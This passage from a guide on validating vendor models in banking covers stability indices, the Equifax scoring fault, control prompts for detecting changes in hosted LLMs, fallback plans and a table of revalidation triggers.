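| 1 (lowest) | 20% | 30% | 0.041 |
| 2 | 20% | 22% | 0.002 |
| 3 | 20% | 18% | 0.002 |
| 4 | 20% | 16% | 0.009 |
| 5 (highest) | 20% | 14% | 0.021 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.075 |

Validators customarily treat 0.10 as a warning and 0.25 as a major shift, so this index of 0.075 would not trigger a warning. But if these are the car lender's borrowers and each band still defaults at its old rate, the overall default rate rises from 4.0% to 5.1%, because default rates range from 11% in the lowest band to 0.5% in the highest. On 10,000 loans, at $6,000 a default, the bank loses about $645,000 more. If the shares had moved the opposite way, with 30% of borrowers in the top band and 14% in the bottom, the index would also be 0.075, but the default rate would fall to 3.2%. The validator should therefore report the expected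 default rate next to the index.

The customary levels are also the same for banks of every size. If a lender scores only 100 applicants a month, its monthly index will exceed 0.10 about 4% of the time by chance. With 10,000 applicants, this would almost never happen, and even an index of 0.01 would reflect a real change.

The index can also stay at zero while the score stops predicting defaults accurately, because it uses no information about repayment. A recession might double defaults in every score band without at first moving borrowers between bands. Since a 24-month default rate takes two years to observe, the bank can watch early signs such as the share of new borrowers who are 30 days late within three months.

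The same formula works for an LLM if the bank sorts questions by type. Suppose the lending assistant fails on 14% of construction loan questions and 0.7% of car loan questions. If construction loans grow from 2% to 10% of questions and car loans shrink from 50% to 42%, the overall failure rate rises from 2% to 3% even though the LLM has not changed. The index is 0.14, above the warning level. Rerunning a fixed set of questions would not reveal this increase, because the fixed set keeps the old mix.

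### The Equifax error

On 17 March 2022, the credit bureau Equifax changed the code on a server that calculated credit scores. According to the CFPB's *Consent Order* (2025), some inputs that depend on dates, such as whether a person had ever been 60 days late on a credit card, then used a fixed date instead of the current one. Equifax applied scoring formulas such as FICO's to these wrong inputs and sold the resulting scores to lenders until 8 April.

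Equifax found in its own analysis that more than 600,000 people had scores at least 10 points too low, including 139,000 whose scores fell by 25 points or more. The CFPB wrote that thousands may have received worse credit terms as a result. It classed the error as an unfair practice because Equifax had put "test code" on a live server. Equifax settled without admitting or denying the findings and paid a $15 million penalty. That figure doesn't measure the harm from this error alone, because the order also covered failures in handling disputes and identity theft (CFPB, *Equifax Inc. and Equifax Information Services LLC*).

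Neither the scoring formulas nor their names had changed, so a lender that had validated the score thoroughly in February would have had no reason to repeat the work in March.

The stability index would almost certainly have missed the error. The order does not give the number of people scored, so this example assumes the fault took 25 points from one applicant in ten. If applicants are spread evenly over five bands, each 40 points wide, about 1.25% of all applicants would move from each band to the one below. The middle bands would gain as many applicants as they lost, so only the top and bottom bands would change, and the index would be 0.002. Even if half of all applicants had lost 25 points, the index would have reached only 0.04.

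A SOC 2 report would have come months too late and might have missed the problem anyway. A vendor's change controls are meant to keep test code off live servers, but an auditor who samples 25 of a year's 400 changes has only about a 6% chance of picking a particular one.

A rescored control sample had the best chance of catching the fault. The bank keeps a set of credit files, has the bureau score them every day and compares the results with the scores on record. If the fault changed the score of one file in ten, a sample of 50 would include at least one affected file 99.5% of the time. If it changed only one in 50, the chance would fall to 64%, and the bank would need about 150 files to reach 95%.

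Whether the check worked would have depended on how the files were designed. In a file that never changes, a late payment grows older every day, so even a correct score drifts upwards. It is better to invent borrowers whose dates move with the calendar, so that one borrower's last late payment is always 14 months old and the correct score never changes. Having the bureau score the files as of a fixed date would also prevent the drift, but it could have hidden this fault. The bureau has to score the invented borrowers on its live server, because a separate simulator would not have had the faulty code.

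If the bureau refuses to score invented files, the bank can buy new scores every week for a few hundred existing borrowers. If 5% of borrowers lose 10 points or more in a normal week, the bank would expect about 15 such drops among 300 borrowers. A fault that caused the same drop for a tenth of the others would raise the number to about 44. The bank can also compare scores from two bureaus for the same applicants. A second score calculated from Equifax's data would have been a poor check on Equifax's wrong scores, because Equifax also sold some of the wrong inputs, and other firms may have used them to calculate their own scores.

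After detecting a problem, the bank has to find everyone it refused or overcharged between the two dates. It can do this only if it stored each score with the date, the model version and the decision.

### Control prompts

For an LLM, the equivalent of a control sample is a fixed set of prompts with known right answers, which the bank reruns on a schedule. The validator can reuse prompts from her approval tests if the application's developers haven't seen them. She stores each prompt with the retrieved documents, the settings, the original answer and its grade.

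Running the prompts in two ways helps the bank find the cause of a change. In the first run, the bank supplies the documents it stored at approval, so only the LLM and the vendor's servers can cause a change. In the second, the application retrieves documents from the live policy manual. If the assistant does as well as before with the stored documents but worse with the live ones, the fault is probably in the bank's documents or search software. Someone has to update the correct answers for the live run whenever the policy changes.

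The number of prompts depends on the size of the change that the bank wants to detect. The usual standard is 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real change, with a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed. If the bank tests each version on a different random set of cases, it needs for each version:

Cases = 7.85 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates, and 7.85 comes from the chosen power and false alarm rate. To distinguish a failure rate of 2% from one of 4%, the bank needs 7.85 × 0.058 ÷ 0.0004, or about 1,140 cases per version. At ten minutes a case, each version takes about 190 hours.

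Running both versions on the same cases reduces the number, because a case that is hard for one version is often hard for the other. The formula becomes:

Cases = 7.85 × (share of cases whose result changes) ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Suppose that, of all cases, the new version fails 2.5% that the old one got right and corrects 0.5% that the old one got wrong. Results then change for 3% of cases, and the bank needs about 590 test cases. Because the bank has already graded the old answers, staff need to grade only the new answers that differ in substance. If the two versions' failures were unrelated, though, about 5.8% of results would change and the saving would disappear.

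Because an LLM's answers vary between runs, the validator should run the whole test set at least twice before approval and record how many results change. The validator also has to account for repeated testing, which makes false alarms more likely. A weekly test with a 5% false alarm rate has a 93% chance of raising at least one false alarm in a year. Cutting the rate to 0.1% a week lowers the yearly chance to 5%, but the bank then needs more test cases to keep the same chance of detecting a real change.

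Few banks will grade 590 answers every week. A reasonable compromise is to send the assistant about 50 prompts a day with answers that software can check, such as the maximum loan on a six-year-old car, and to run the full set every quarter and whenever the vendor announces a change or the daily results look odd. Fifty prompts are too few to distinguish a 2% error rate from a 4% one, but they will show if the assistant has started to fail on a third of its questions.

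### Evidence that hosted models change

The best-known early evidence that a vendor model's performance can change between versions is *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023). Chen and colleagues asked the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June, while the accuracy of GPT-3.5, a weaker model, rose from 49.6% to 76.2%.

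The fall in GPT-4's accuracy is weaker evidence of worse arithmetic than it seems. Half of the numbers were prime, and the June version called nearly all of them composite, which gives an accuracy of about 50%. The prompt told the model to reason step by step. The March version did, but the June version gave only a one-word answer. Without that instruction, the March version scored only 59.6%. A bank could see a similar drop in accuracy if its prompt relied on behavior that changes in the next version.

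*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) points out that OpenAI sold the March and June versions under separate labels. The study comparing them is therefore evidence about new releases, and customers who kept the March version would not have seen the June results. That study does not show whether vendors change a model without changing its label, but researchers have since developed statistical tests for this.

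In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) compared hosted versions of Meta's Llama models with the weights Meta published. They collected about ten answers to each of 25 prompts from both sources and counted how often two answers had the same word fragment in the same position. If answers from different sources match less often than answers from the same source, the two models probably differ. In summer 2024, 11 of 31 hosted versions failed the test, and some were further from Meta's weights than a different language model would have been. Each audit cost less than $1.

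A provider can cause such a difference by quantising the model, which means storing its weights with less precision to save money. The test is less reliable at detecting this than the original results suggest. In experiments on a smaller model, *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that the test's power to detect quantisation was usually close to 5%, no better than its false alarm rate. Differences in serving software could also make two copies of the same model look different. *API-TAIL* (2026) addresses this by allowing for legitimate differences in how providers run a model. Its method kept false alarms within its limit on all 26 honest services, and needed only a few hundred requests to detect a provider that answered 10% of them with another model. The method scores the answers locally, so it probably works only for models whose weights a bank can download.

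Chauvin and colleagues found a much cheaper test. They send the model the letter "x" and ask for one word fragment in reply, along with the probabilities the model gave to the most likely candidates. These probabilities vary between requests, so the test compares averages over many requests. It could detect a single step of further training, and hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 for Gao and colleagues' test.

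They used it to check 189 hosted models every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes at 7 of the 10 providers. Of the 37 changes, 34 affected models with published weights. They found none among the 19 models that OpenAI hosted itself, but two among the four on Microsoft's Azure. The 19 OpenAI-hosted models were observed for a combined 6.9 years, so their rate of change could still be as high as 0.43 per model per year.

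None of the providers confirmed a change. Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, although Nebius said it makes changes regularly. The test also can't distinguish new weights from new hardware, and it is so sensitive that many of the changes it detects may have no effect on a bank's answers. It works best as a signal to run the bank's control prompts. Many banks can't use it, though, because only 23% of the models reached through the gateway OpenRouter returned the probabilities it requires.

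OpenAI used to return a code with each answer to identify the configuration that produced it. For *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) sent the same prompt to OpenAI's models 69,600 times between March and May 2026. Each dated version, which customers tend to regard as fixed, returned between 37 and 163 different codes. OpenAI has since marked the code as deprecated and left it out of its newer interface.

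The August 2024 version of GPT-4o returned 129 codes in the later study, yet Chauvin and colleagues had detected no change in its output between June and December 2025. Although the periods differ, the most likely explanation is that OpenAI constantly changes the systems around a dated version and that most of these changes barely affect the answers. Ristea and Mavroudis want providers' hardware to sign each answer with proof of the exact configuration. A bank that received such proofs would still need control prompts to identify the few harmful changes.

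### Faults on the developer's side

Anthropic has described in unusual detail how three faults in its systems degraded Claude's answers in August and September 2025 while the model names stayed the same. One sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers meant for much longer inputs. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), this affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour, on 31 August. Another corrupted the output, and the third, in a compiler, affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

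The first fault began on 5 August and sent about 0.8% of requests to the wrong servers, according to Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025). At that rate, a bank that sent 50 control prompts a day would have had one misrouted every two or three days, and Claude might well have answered it correctly anyway. At the peak rate, about eight of the 50 would have been misrouted. The output fault was easier to spot because it sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers.

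Exposure also depended on where a customer bought the model. On Amazon's Bedrock service, the first fault peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests, and on Google's Vertex AI it stayed below 0.0004%. The other two faults didn't reach those services. A bank should send its control prompts through the same reseller as its real work. It should also use many separate sessions, because a conversation that landed on a wrong server tended to stay there.

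Anthropic's own evaluations missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. On 12 September, more than five weeks after the first fault began, Anthropic reported on its incident page, *Model output quality* (2025), that it had found the causes and put remedies in place. Users' complaints had been the better signal. A bank can collect similar complaints cheaply by giving officers a button to report a bad answer and tracking the number of reports per 1,000 answers.

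A second episode shows that control prompts can miss changes in the software around a model. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints from March and April 2026 to changes in the company's coding product and two related tools. Anthropic had lowered the default amount of reasoning, introduced a bug that deleted Claude's earlier reasoning, and added an instruction to keep answers short. The LLM that other firms rent through Anthropic's API was unaffected, so a bank that tested only that LLM would have missed the problems in the finished product.

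The bug appeared only in sessions left idle for more than an hour. It passed code reviews and automated tests, and a control prompt in a new session would not have triggered it. If loan officers leave the assistant open over lunch, some control cases should include a long pause. The instruction to be brief had passed several weeks of internal testing before a broader set of evaluations showed a 3% drop.

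### Withdrawal and fallback

Developers usually announce a hosted model's retirement date in advance, but the notice can be too short for a bank that depends on the model in many places. Suppose a bank has 12 applications on one LLM and two validators, who each need three weeks to revalidate an application. Revalidating all 12 takes 18 weeks, so if the developer gives 60 days' notice, the bank will have finished only four when the model is retired. The bank can avoid this by starting when the successor comes out, rather than waiting for the retirement notice, and by revalidating the most material applications first.

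Governments can also remove a model with little or no warning. According to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), the US Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June 2026 to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The models came back on 1 July. Any bank that had built an application on either model needed a replacement for those 19 days, and a contract promising six months' notice would have been of little use.

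The OCC's framework for examiners provides for such interruptions. According to Morrison Foerster's summary, a bank may document and test how it would suspend, replace and recover its more consequential or autonomous AI systems. A usable fallback for the lending assistant would need the following.

- **A substitute that the bank has already validated.** The validator runs the same control prompts on it, with a prompt rewritten to suit it, and repeats the test when either the substitute or the application changes. If it fails on 4% of questions instead of 2%, the bank can decide in advance to use it only for car loans.
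- **A different point of failure.** An older model from the same developer might have been enough in June, but it would not help if the developer's whole service failed. A model from another developer would, unless both run on the same cloud company's servers.
- **Access and capacity.** The bank needs a signed contract, a finished security review and reserved capacity, because other customers will be moving to the same few substitutes on the same day.
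- **Someone with authority to switch.** The bank should name that person, set the conditions for switching and rehearse it, for instance by sending 1% of questions to the substitute every week.
- **A way to work without any LLM.** If the policy team took four minutes over each of 50,000 questions a month, it would need about 21 full-time staff. The bank is more likely to have officers look up simple rules themselves and to keep the policy team for the difficult cases.

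A bank that uses a purchased credit score also needs a fallback score, and it can easily get the cut-off for that score wrong. A score of 620 may correspond to a 4% default rate with one vendor and 7% with another. The bank should test the fallback score on its archived loans and set a separate cut-off before it needs to switch.

Switching back to the original model is also a change, so the bank should first rerun the control prompts. The developer may have altered the model or its filters while the model was offline.

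### When to validate again

The OCC's framework suggests that a bank may reassess its use of an AI system when a material change occurs, but doesn't require reassessment. Deciding which changes are material is easier before they happen, when nobody is waiting to launch a product. In the table below, full revalidation repeats the whole approval test, while partial revalidation covers only what the event could have affected. A bank can do less when its use of the system is immaterial.

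The bank should compare each new result with both the previous result and the result at approval. If seven successive versions each add 0.3 percentage points to a failure rate of 2%, each increase is too small to detect with 590 cases, but together they raise the rate to about 4%.

| Event | Revalidation | What the bank does |
|---|---|---|
| The bank starts using the model for a new purpose or type of customer | Full | Treats it as a new approval |
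| The vendor releases a new version of a credit score | Full | Scores archived applications under both versions and resets the cut-off |
| The developer replaces the LLM with a successor | Full | Repeats the approval test, including the written cases for rare situations |
| The bank switches to a substitute it hasn't validated | Full | Limits its use until the test is finished |
| The vendor retrains a fraud model with the same method and inputs | Partial | Replays recent cases and compares recall and precision |
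| The bank edits the prompt or the policy manual | Partial | Runs the control prompts and adds cases on the part that changed |
| The bank buys the same LLM through another cloud company | Partial | Runs the control prompts through the new route |
| The stability index passes 0.10 | Partial | Checks results by segment; moves to full revalidation above 0.25 |
| Control prompts fail significantly more often | Partial | Restricts the model and looks for the cause; moves to full revalidation if it finds none |
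| The vendor reports a fault such as wrong scores | Partial | Rescores the control files and reviews the decisions made during the fault |
| The bank switches to a substitute it has validated | Partial | Runs the control prompts on the day |
| A probability test raises an alarm, but the control prompts show no change | None | Records the date and the result |
| The vendor changes its prices or owner but not the product | None | Leaves it to the staff who oversee the vendor |
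| A year passes with stable customers, no known changes and clean monitoring results | None | Records why the earlier validation still applies |
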